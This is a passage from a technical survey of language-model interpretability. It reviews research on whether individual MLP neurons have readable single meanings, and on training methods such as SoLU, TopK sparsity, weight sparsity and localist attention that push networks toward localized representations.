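A code that suits the brain might not suit an artificial network, and vice versa. Neurons use energy to fire, they die, and the hippocampus has to store some events after a single exposure. A language model is trained on the same data many times, its units are reliable, and an ordinary transformer uses as much computation for a silent neuron as for an active one. The most informative experiment would be to switch off all the cells in a patient's brain that respond to a particular person, then test what the patient no longer knows. Researchers can do the equivalent experiment on a language model, but not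 on a patient.

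## How readable are individual neurons in current language models?

Researchers can record and ablate any neuron in a language model, but between 2020 and 2023 most came to think that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. Several groups challenged that view with new measurements in 2026, and others have since disputed how much those measurements prove.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

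Much of the early work was on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others described a neuron in it that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata recalls that they found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the network's last layer. They also described a circuit in which the signal from a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of these neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks that showed such storage was at least possible.

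Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to write explanations of neurons, then scored the explanations. By the project's most lenient measure, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable.

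Shone and Dunlap list other discouraging findings. Explanations of a neuron changed when researchers used a different set of texts. A model's representation of a concept seemed to change from one layer to the next, so a label that fitted in layer 10 might not help in layer 20. Some knowledge, such as facts about athletes or cities, seemed to be spread over many neurons.

Most of the field therefore turned to sparse autoencoders and to transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate an MLP's computation using a longer list of rarely active features. Arora and colleagues point out that these networks only approximate the model, which leaves an error that nobody can interpret. One feature can also split into several, or absorb part of another, so the features may be polysemantic. Applying these networks throughout a model's training also takes extra computation.

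### A fairer comparison

Earlier studies had compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features and found that circuits built from neurons were much larger. Arora and colleagues suspected that the comparison was unfair. They repeated it on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each unit contributes to the preference for the right verb. They then kept only the units with the largest contributions, fixed the rest at their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. The score was

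faithfulness = (preference with the circuit alone − preference with everything ablated) / (preference in the full model − preference with everything ablated)

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit accounts for the whole preference. A second test was to ablate only the circuit, which should remove the preference if the circuit left out nothing important.

Earlier studies had usually measured the output of the MLP, after the model had already added up the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoder features. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, which is about as many as the number of features needed. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, although the count of 200 includes a neuron twice if it is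 used at two places in a sentence.

Verb agreement is a simple skill, so Arora and colleagues also tried questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. For this question, their method selected 257 neurons. They sorted 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Strengthening or weakening five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. On most of their 50 questions, adjusting one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

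The adjustments are good evidence that these neurons matter, but the labels are weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for having descriptions that made sense and set aside the other 234. Some of the chosen descriptions fit only loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A small circuit also doesn't require neurons with single meanings, since a network could carry out a task with a few neurons that each do several other things.

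### How many jobs does a neuron have?

Counting a neuron's meanings is harder in current models because most of their neurons have two sets of incoming weights, **g** and **u**. If **x** is the state of the residual stream, then

activation = SiLU(**g** · **x**) × (**u** · **x**)

SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If **u** · **x** is −3, for example, the activation is about −11.8 when **g** · **x** is 4 (gate open) and about 0.2 when **g** · **x** is −4 (gate nearly closed). A neuron can therefore have strong activations of either sign, and it may respond to different things with each. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

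In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

This result and the 1.7 percent from 2023 come from different models and different tests, so the contrast doesn't by itself show a complete reversal. The OpenAI project scored how well an explanation predicted a neuron's activations, whereas the test in Cammarata's audits is whether the things a neuron responds to belong together. Arora and colleagues suggest that gates and mixture-of-experts designs may have made neurons sparser in newer models. Nobody has yet said how much of the difference is due to better models, how much to better tools and how much to a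 more generous standard.

Cammarata also has a different explanation for the neurons that still look polysemantic. Under superposition, a network that runs out of neurons puts unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they don't interfere. Under what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, a neuron starts with one pattern and extends it step by step. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would have trouble connecting the first pattern with the last.

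The best evidence for this view so far comes from image models. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had a separate neuron for each kind. If lack of space forced unrelated concepts to share neurons, the smaller networks should have had more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata also went back to the circuit from 2020 and found that no later neuron recovers "car" from the combination of dog neurons.

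These results count against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, but they are less conclusive about whether language model neurons have single meanings. A chain of small, sensible steps can lead from one concept to a very different one, and a researcher who looks for a link between two concepts can often find one. The "do it yourself" neuron responds to patterns that have little in common, even if we know how it came to do so. In Plaut and McClelland's terms, recursive generalization explains how a unit came to have high perplexity but does not lower that perplexity.

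Tigges and colleagues tried to count a neuron's functions in a way that depends less on whether topics sound alike. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they traced the circuit around each activation of a neuron, meaning the earlier neurons that drove it and the later ones that used its output. They then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Two passages on different topics can belong to one mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode with by far the largest effect on the model's output. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that they consider truly polysemantic.

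Counting a neuron's topics gives larger numbers than counting its modes. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits the explanation of a neuron into conditions that can be tested separately, then groups conditions with similar meanings. A preliminary version of the method found about five groups per neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron's groups included one for causation and another for the use of prepositions. The two counts don't contradict each other, since they come from different models and a neuron could well have five topics and one mode.

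Words with several senses cause a similar problem. A neuron that responds to both the river and the financial sense of "bank" is polysemantic if one counts meanings but monosemantic if one counts words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that such shared word forms distort measures of superposition. In the 12-layer models it covers, fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in any layer responded very differently to different senses of the same word. A classifier could identify the sense from those neurons with over 90 percent accuracy, but it did hardly better than chance with the others. Most neurons in these small models seem to respond to a word's form, and the information about its sense is concentrated in a few.

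Cammarata accepts that the share of neurons that respond to only one thing depends on what counts as one thing, and considers the exact figure unimportant. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether neurons are worth studying. This dependence on a definition is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to compare two models or predict whether a neuron will respond to an untested input.

### What the "John" neuron adds

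All these counts are based on the inputs that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, which gives a different result for some neurons.

One example is the neuron mentioned earlier, number 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which responds both to the password cracker John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates it doesn't include "John".

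The neuron has a fixed output vector, **w**, and its gate is open only when its activation is negative. In the example above, the activation is −11.8, so the neuron adds −11.8 × **w**, which is the same as 11.8 × (−**w**). Understanding the neuron therefore requires interpreting −**w**, because the neuron hardly ever adds anything in the direction of **w** itself.

Shone and Dunlap did this with the J-lens, a technique that translates a direction inside the model into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that it uses Jacobians, which are tables of how much a slight change in each number in an earlier state changes each number in a later state. Averaging these tables over many positions in many texts gives a single linear map for each layer. The map gives "John" when applied to −**w**. Other parts of the model determine when that word is needed.

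In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This answers the earlier worry that a neuron's label might fit only one layer.

Each pole of a neuron can only add a multiple of one direction, so it couldn't add "John" in one context and "Paris" in another. The 1 percent figure concerns whether that one direction combines unrelated concepts, which it rarely does. This matters because superposition could have produced neurons that add "John" and "Paris" together every time. But the result doesn't make the inputs that activate a neuron any less varied. Someone who sees that the "John" neuron is active knows that the model is more likely to say "John", but not whether the text concerns hacking or scripture.

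The figure also depends on the J-lens, since a concept that the lens misses can't show up in a count of unrelated concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey note that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average, and their improved version works mostly by discarding them.

### Can a description predict what a neuron will do?

A description that sounds sensible may still be wrong, so Tigges and colleagues tested whether their descriptions of neurons made correct predictions. They had AI agents study each neuron and describe it in words. Another model, given the description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

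Ablating a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. In the hardest test, Tigges and colleagues replaced the missing activations with simulated ones, which a model had guessed token by token from the neuron's description alone. Where neurons are strongly active, this undid 73 percent of the damage that any such replacement could have undone. This is probably the best single result in favour of readable neurons, because a vague description would not give the right strength at the right token.

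The 95 percent accuracy is less impressive because random text is easy to rule out. The description "Colorado" would do well even if the neuron responded only to the state's ski resorts. Accuracy on such a test is also a poor guide to how often a description would be wrong in ordinary use. If one passage in 1,000 activates a neuron, and the description gives the wrong answer for 5 percent of both activating and non-activating passages, it would produce about 50 false alarms and one correct detection per 1,000 passages.

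Strong activations are also the easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence through the highest and lowest 3 percent of their activations, and that descriptions are most precise there. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for Donald Trump that also activates, more weakly, for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. The concept becomes broader as the activation becomes weaker, as in human concept cells, so the number of things such a neuron stands for depends on the activation threshold one chooses.

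testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a more general objection, that all these results may depend on the texts researchers used. The blogger would like to see tests on random strings of words, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on malicious prompts written to get around a model's safety training. An explanation of the model's behavior should also be more informative than simply reading the prompt.

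The objection is a good one because averages over ordinary text can hide large effects on unusual text. Tigges and colleagues found that ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the model's expert blocks raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9 percent. If the weak activations matter for just one token in 100, and those tokens are about as hard to predict as the rest, the loss on them could almost quadruple while the average rose by the same 2.9 percent. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it is consistent with the reported average.

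### How many neurons does a model need at once?

The ablation result came from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, to see whether the result holds more widely. They allowed each model's loss to rise by the same 2.9 percent and measured how many of its most active neurons it had to keep for each token.

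In all four families of dense models, which run every neuron for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
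| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These shares are much larger than the 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues kept, partly because they never ablated the shared expert, a block of neurons that runs for every token. When inneratom-ai included that block, the original rule kept about 18 percent of the model's active neurons. When inneratom-ai instead ranked all the active neurons together and kept the strongest, the model needed 12 percent.

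The post's title is stronger than these measurements support. They show how many neurons matter for a token, but not whether each one has a clear meaning. inneratom-ai has yet to publish a planned test of the 90 percent estimate. A model could use 286,000 perfectly readable neurons at once, but without some way to group or summarize them, their readability would be of limited help to someone who wants a complete account of one prediction.

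In the same study, inneratom-ai questions how selective the neurons in mixture-of-experts models really are. In these models, a component called the router chooses the experts that process each token. An expert's neurons can look very selective just because the router sends them only certain kinds of token. To test this, the researchers took two such models and grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of the selectivity in those two models comes from the sorting. The researchers haven't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

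If the router does most of the sorting, a neuron's label is correct for the tokens the neuron receives. But the label describes the combined behavior of the router and the neuron, so it may become incorrect if further training changes the routing.

Another comparison across sizes suggests that the average neuron may be a poor guide to the whole population. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models. They ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of models with up to 30 billion parameters and counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart by correlation. Untrained networks produced few matches. Matches between trained models probably reflect something in the data, since two models are unlikely to arrive at the same arbitrary mixture of concepts.

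The number of matched neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many matched ones, so their share falls to about a fifth of what it was. The matched neurons became more selective in larger models, while the unmatched neurons, a growing majority, remained less selective.

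This seems to conflict with Cammarata's estimate that 90 percent of poles have one main job. Part of the conflict may come from the difference between selectivity and readability. A neuron that responds to every comma has low selectivity but is easy to describe. Most of the language models in the comparison were also older designs, such as GPT-2 and Pythia. Still, Dravid and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that a sample of well-understood neurons represents the rest.

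### Few concepts per neuron, many neurons per concept

Most of these studies ask how many concepts a neuron serves. A localist code also requires that each concept depend on one unit or a set of copies, and that is a separate question. A simple count connects the two. If one adds up the concepts that each neuron serves, the total must equal the sum of the neurons that each concept uses, so

neurons × average concepts per neuron = concepts × average neurons per concept

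If each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B served exactly one concept, the model could have at most 458,752 concepts. With six neurons per concept, the limit would be about 76,000, and with 200 it would be about 2,300. Counting each neuron's two poles separately would at most double these limits. A model that knows more facts than this must store at least some of them in combinations of neurons, however readable each neuron is.

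In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched the same model for small groups of neurons that perform a function together, to find out how many neurons a single function needs. For each of 10 million prompts, they estimated which five neurons in each layer most influenced the next word, then looked for neurons that appeared together on these lists unusually often. A group passed their test on a new prompt if removing it substantially changed the model's prediction, and if keeping it while removing almost all other MLP neurons in the same layers left the prediction nearly unchanged.

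One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally gives "essential" a probability of 75 percent. Without the six neurons, the most likely word is "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested 8,000 prompts that ended in "an" and measured how much the prediction changed using KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. The median was only 0.053 when they kept those six, plus four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and removed the other 86,006 neurons in those layers.

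On 100 of these prompts, removing any one of the six neurons in this group made almost no difference. Together they resemble a localist unit with several copies of differing strength. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. One function can therefore depend on a single neuron while another of similar size still works after losing any one of its neurons, and nobody could tell which is which by recording activity alone.

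Groups of at most 128 neurons passed the test on 10.3 percent of new prompts, against 3 percent for randomly shuffled groups. A prompt counted as explained if a group accounted for the contribution of just one layer, and requiring at least 12 layers reduced the figure to 3.3 percent. The search examined only the last position in each prompt and probably missed groups that appear in few texts, so the true share could be much higher. But most of the groups it found handle common phrases or lower the probability of particular words, and only 3.7 percent retrieve information or compute something.

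Facts appear to be more spread out. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so one could still read the fact from them. These results support the earlier observation that facts are distributed but contradict the conclusion that this makes neurons unreadable.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests why neurons might be readable even when other parts of the model use superposition. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Most of their output directions have to overlap, so the need for compression is much greater in the residual stream than among the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference. If that is right, an overseer might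 be able to read a neuron's activation directly but would still need a lens or a trained network to read the residual stream.

The best comparison for current language models may be the letter level of McClelland and Rumelhart's reading model, where each unit has a clear meaning but a word is a pattern over four units. Language model neurons seem similar, though less tidy. The code is often close to localist for simple properties, such as "say John" or "the last word was *an*", but mostly distributed for facts. Switching off the "John" neuron would not be enough to delete the fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel, and it might make the model worse at naming the password cracker John the Ripper.

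## How can training push a network toward localized representations?

Developers can try to change the mixture of localist and distributed codes that ordinary training produces, since they choose the architecture, the training objective and the data. They can limit how many units are active at once, how many connections each unit has or how widely attention spreads. They can also decide in advance which part of the network should represent a concept.

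### What gradient descent does by itself

Gradient descent sometimes localizes features without any added pressure. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves this for a toy model with three attention heads and three features. Each head has four weights for each feature, *q*, *k*, *v* and *o*, and contributes

*c* = *o* × *v* × tanh(*q* × *k*)

Only the sum of the three heads' contributions has to be right, so each feature could be split among the heads in any way. But if the starting weights are random and small enough, training concentrates each feature in one head.

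A rough calculation shows how one head can end up supplying the whole sum. When the weights are small, a head's contribution is about equal to the product of its four weights, and each weight grows in proportion to the product of the other three. If all four weights start at 0.02 in one head and at 0.01 in another, the larger ones grow eight times as fast at first. By the time they reach 0.5, the smaller ones have only reached about 0.0115. The first head soon supplies the full sum required, and the weights stop growing.

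This puts each feature in one head, but one head can still hold several features. The toy model learns the three features independently, so the chance that they end up in three different heads is only 2/9. Large language models also start from larger weights and usually train with Adam, so the theorem may not apply to them. Most researchers who want localized codes therefore add a constraint.

### Fewer active neurons

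One option is to reward selective units directly in the training objective, as some researchers have done with image classifiers. In 2022, Elhage and others at Anthropic instead changed how a transformer's MLP neurons compute their activations. With their softmax linear unit (SoLU), the neurons in a layer compete with one another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the formula. If *uᵢ* is the weighted sum of neuron *i*'s inputs, then

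activation of neuron *i* = *uᵢ* × e^(*uᵢ*) / (e^(*u*₁) + e^(*u*₂) + …)

The fraction is the neuron's share in the competition, and the shares add up to 1. In a layer of four neurons, a feature might produce the inputs 4, 0, 0 and 0. The first neuron then has a share of 0.95 and an activation of 3.8. If the feature is instead spread evenly, with inputs of 2, 2, 2 and 2, each neuron has a share of 0.25 and an activation of 0.5. Both input vectors have length 4, but the output has length 3.8 in the first case and 1 in the second. A feature therefore keeps its strength only if its input is concentrated almost entirely on one neuron.

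To test the effect, members of the team looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They judged 600 neurons from pairs of models with between 1 and 64 layers. They quickly found a clear explanation for 35 percent of the neurons in ordinary models and 60 percent of those in SoLU models.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. The team removed this penalty by adding layer normalization after SoLU, which subtracts the layer's average activation and divides by the standard deviation, but this step can also undo the competition. Suppose a distributed feature gives four neurons the inputs 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2. SoLU shrinks these to about 0.06, −0.04, 0.06 and −0.04. Normalization then turns them into 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the pattern reaches the next layer at full strength. If a fifth neuron has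 an activation of 3.8 at the same time, the standard deviation is about 30 times larger and the pattern almost disappears.

The team suspected that SoLU models therefore contain hidden features. Features that line up with single neurons dominate whenever they are active, while features spread over many neurons have a large effect only when no dominant one is present. Someone who looked only at the activations before normalization could wrongly believe that the readable neurons represented all of the model's features. Barez and colleagues conclude that constraining one part of a network may not remove the pressure to compress information.

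A stricter limit leaves no faint activity to amplify. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models on children's stories with the following rule in every MLP:

MLP(**x**) = *V*ₒᵤₜ · TopK(ReLU(*V*ᵢₙ**x**))

TopK keeps the *K* largest activations and sets all the others to exactly zero. The main model has five layers of 8,192 neurons, and only eight neurons per layer are active for each token. A second language model described 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used each description to sort 20 passages into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. It was right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was 60.5 percent for an ordinary model with the same prediction error and 66.7 percent for a model with as many neurons as the main one but no limit on activity, so most of the improvement comes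 from the limit.

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 percent. With only 11 neurons left on, it keeps 95 percent of that probability. The 11 include neurons for the words at the end of the prompt, one for a hungry character and several that promote "eat". Removing only these 11 neurons still leaves a fifth of the original probability, so other neurons can also contribute to the prediction. Of 15 further prompts, 14 had circuits of at most 50 neurons that met the same 95 percent standard, and the median size was 12.

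The researchers trained 35 models of different widths and levels of sparsity, and found that the loss roughly follows

loss = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

where *M* is the number of MLP neurons per layer divided by 256, the width of the residual stream. By this formula, reducing *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about as much as making the layer 2.3 times as wide lowers it. The cost is higher in comparison with an ordinary model. The ordinary model that matched the main model's loss had only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. An ordinary processor also has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight. Very wide and sparse models waste neurons as well: in the most extreme one, 22.9 percent almost never became active.

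The researchers also trained a narrower, dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. They thus demonstrated directly, though only in a small model, that compressing a readable network can produce polysemantic neurons.

Because the sparse model's true units are known, it can also be used to check how well researchers can extract features after training. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, and gave each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. They then compared the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream with the closest vector each method found. The average similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder and 0.71 for the transcoder. Extraction was inexact even under these favourable conditions, which is an argument for building in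 readable units from the start.

### Fewer connections

Developers can limit the number of connections instead of limiting activity. If a concept is spread over 50 units, a later unit may need many connections to read it. A tight limit on connections therefore makes spread-out codes harder to use.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied such a limit at OpenAI. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The training algorithm still computed gradients for the zeroed weights, so a connection could return if it became useful. The researchers also limited activity mildly, allowing about one activation in four to be nonzero.

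To test whether this made the models easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They gave each node, such as a neuron or a channel in an attention head, an adjustable number *τ*. If *τ* was positive, the node worked normally. Otherwise, they fixed its activation at its average. An optimizer adjusted these numbers to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. An on-off switch has no slope for the optimizer to follow, so they used the slope of a smooth curve instead.

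The target loss on each task was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on Python code. Fixing only a circuit's nodes at their average values severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The clearest circuit closes strings. A string in Python that opens with a single quote must end with one, and likewise for double quotes. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works as follows:

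1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quote. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string, where it determines which quote comes next.

The second neuron is localist for the type of quote, but its sign distinguishes the types, so they don't have separate units. The circuit's signals have few other uses. The two neurons and the channels that carry their signals have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that a person could trace such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. The circuits that count nested brackets or track whether a variable holds a set or a string would be harder to trace, because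 they have many more outside connections. In complex tasks, the researchers found some concepts still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

With the number of nonzero weights held fixed, a larger model predicted code better and had smaller circuits. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have also not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect scattered nonzero weights will probably never be as efficient as full matrices, so they do not propose the method for building the most capable models.

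They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with connections called bridges between the two at each layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones and a decoder that turns them back. Training also included runs that start in one model and finish in the other, so that the sparse model had to perform similar computations at each layer.

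The researchers then changed individual readable channels in the sparse model and translated each change into the dense one. Changing the channel for quote type made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. Changing a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers. For larger models, Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged model only on important behaviors, such as deception.

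### Do the small circuits show what the model does?

The 16-fold figure depends on the pruning method, which later work has called into question. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on sentences from children's stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and results on the third were mixed. Drori then tested whether pruning could find a circuit for a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. A small circuit that performs well therefore doesn't prove that the full model works that way.

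Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could either match the pronoun to the first name or pick the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender, and the full model was right on 81 percent of those sentences. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs produced circuits that performed well on the original examples. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender, so they could not have been following the full model's rule.

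Layer normalization again causes part of the problem. Removing most nodes weakens the remaining signal, and the final normalization scales it back up. So a few nodes that contribute only slightly to the right answer in the full model can produce that answer on their own in the pruned model. When Drori kept the scaling fixed at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

Drori mostly set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues had fixed them at their averages. Using averages may be more faithful, but even the choice between "he" and "she" then took about 100 nodes. Korznikov and colleagues also set everything outside their circuits to zero, so their median of 12 neurons needs the same check. One reader of Drori's post suggested removing random or deliberately awkward subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, because removing them all together can make important effects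 cancel out. Drori stresses that the results show a flaw in the pruning method, not in sparse training.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruned circuits altogether by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule, in the form of a Python function, for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies and calculate

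recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

A recovery of 1 means that the rule covers every case in which the weight matters. The rule must reach a recovery of at least 0.75, and restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply must recover no more than 0.25. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all positions, and its average score must hold up across ten new samples of text.

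| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design as Drori's | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share a design and training data. It is good evidence that sparse training makes weights more readable, and it doesn't rely on the disputed circuits. But even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights have no reliable short rule. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter have one.

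Another approach is to delete most of the weights in a trained model. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning a vision transformer in this way made its weights more modular, but not its computation. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes deleting only interference weights, which are misleading connections between features. They arise because features affect one another through a residual stream that has fewer dimensions than there are features, so two features can appear strongly connected even if they never interact in real text. If researchers could identify interference weights, deleting them might uncover a sparse model inside the dense one.

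### Narrower attention

Joachim Diederich has proposed a way to localize attention. For each token, an attention head compares a query vector **q** with the key vectors **k** of the available tokens. It then takes more information from tokens whose keys match better, in proportion to e^(**q**·**k**/*τ*). The temperature *τ* controls how sharply the head favours the best match. Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs A Mathematical Framework for Dynamic Locality Control*, divides the input into blocks and adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

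total loss = prediction loss + Σ over heads *h* and blocks *i* of *αᵢ*⁽ʰ⁾ (‖*W*_{Q,i}⁽ʰ⁾‖ + ‖*W*_{K,i}⁽ʰ⁾‖) + *β*‖*W*_V‖²

*W*_Q, *W*_K and *W*_V are the weights that produce the queries, the keys and the information the head passes on. Diederich calls the *α*s the locality dial. The first penalty can push whole groups of weights to exactly zero because it uses the length of each group, not the square of that length.

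Diederich's theorem says that if every *α* is above a certain threshold, then at the best solution each head's query and key weights are zero outside a single block. It assumes that the keys in the correct block already match the query better than those in any other block, by an average margin of at least *δ*. The threshold is

(*C*′/*τ*) × e^(−*δ*/*τ*)

where *C*′ depends on the data and the size of the block.

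The assumed margin accounts for most of the concentration of attention. With Diederich's settings for the localist mode, *δ* = 2 and *τ* = 0.1, a token in the correct block gets at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as much attention as one elsewhere whenever the margin holds, even before the penalty has any effect. An average margin also doesn't guarantee a margin for each query, so Diederich requires one for every query in the next paper. The margin depends on the same weights that the penalty shrinks, so a strong penalty could make the assumption false.

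The next paper, *AILA First Experiments with Localist Language Models* (2025), tests the method on Wikipedia text with a two-layer transformer of about 23 million parameters. Each block is five consecutive tokens. Diederich measured the spread of attention as entropy in bits, which can be converted into an equivalent number of equally attended tokens. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

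| Dial setting | Entropy | Equivalent number of tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully distributed) | 7.18 bits | 145 | 4.66 |
| 0.4 | 7.17 bits | 144 | 4.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.14 bits | 141 | 4.65 |
| 0.8 | 7.01 bits | 129 | 9.81 |
| 1 (fully localist) | 5.36 bits | 41 | 8.51 |

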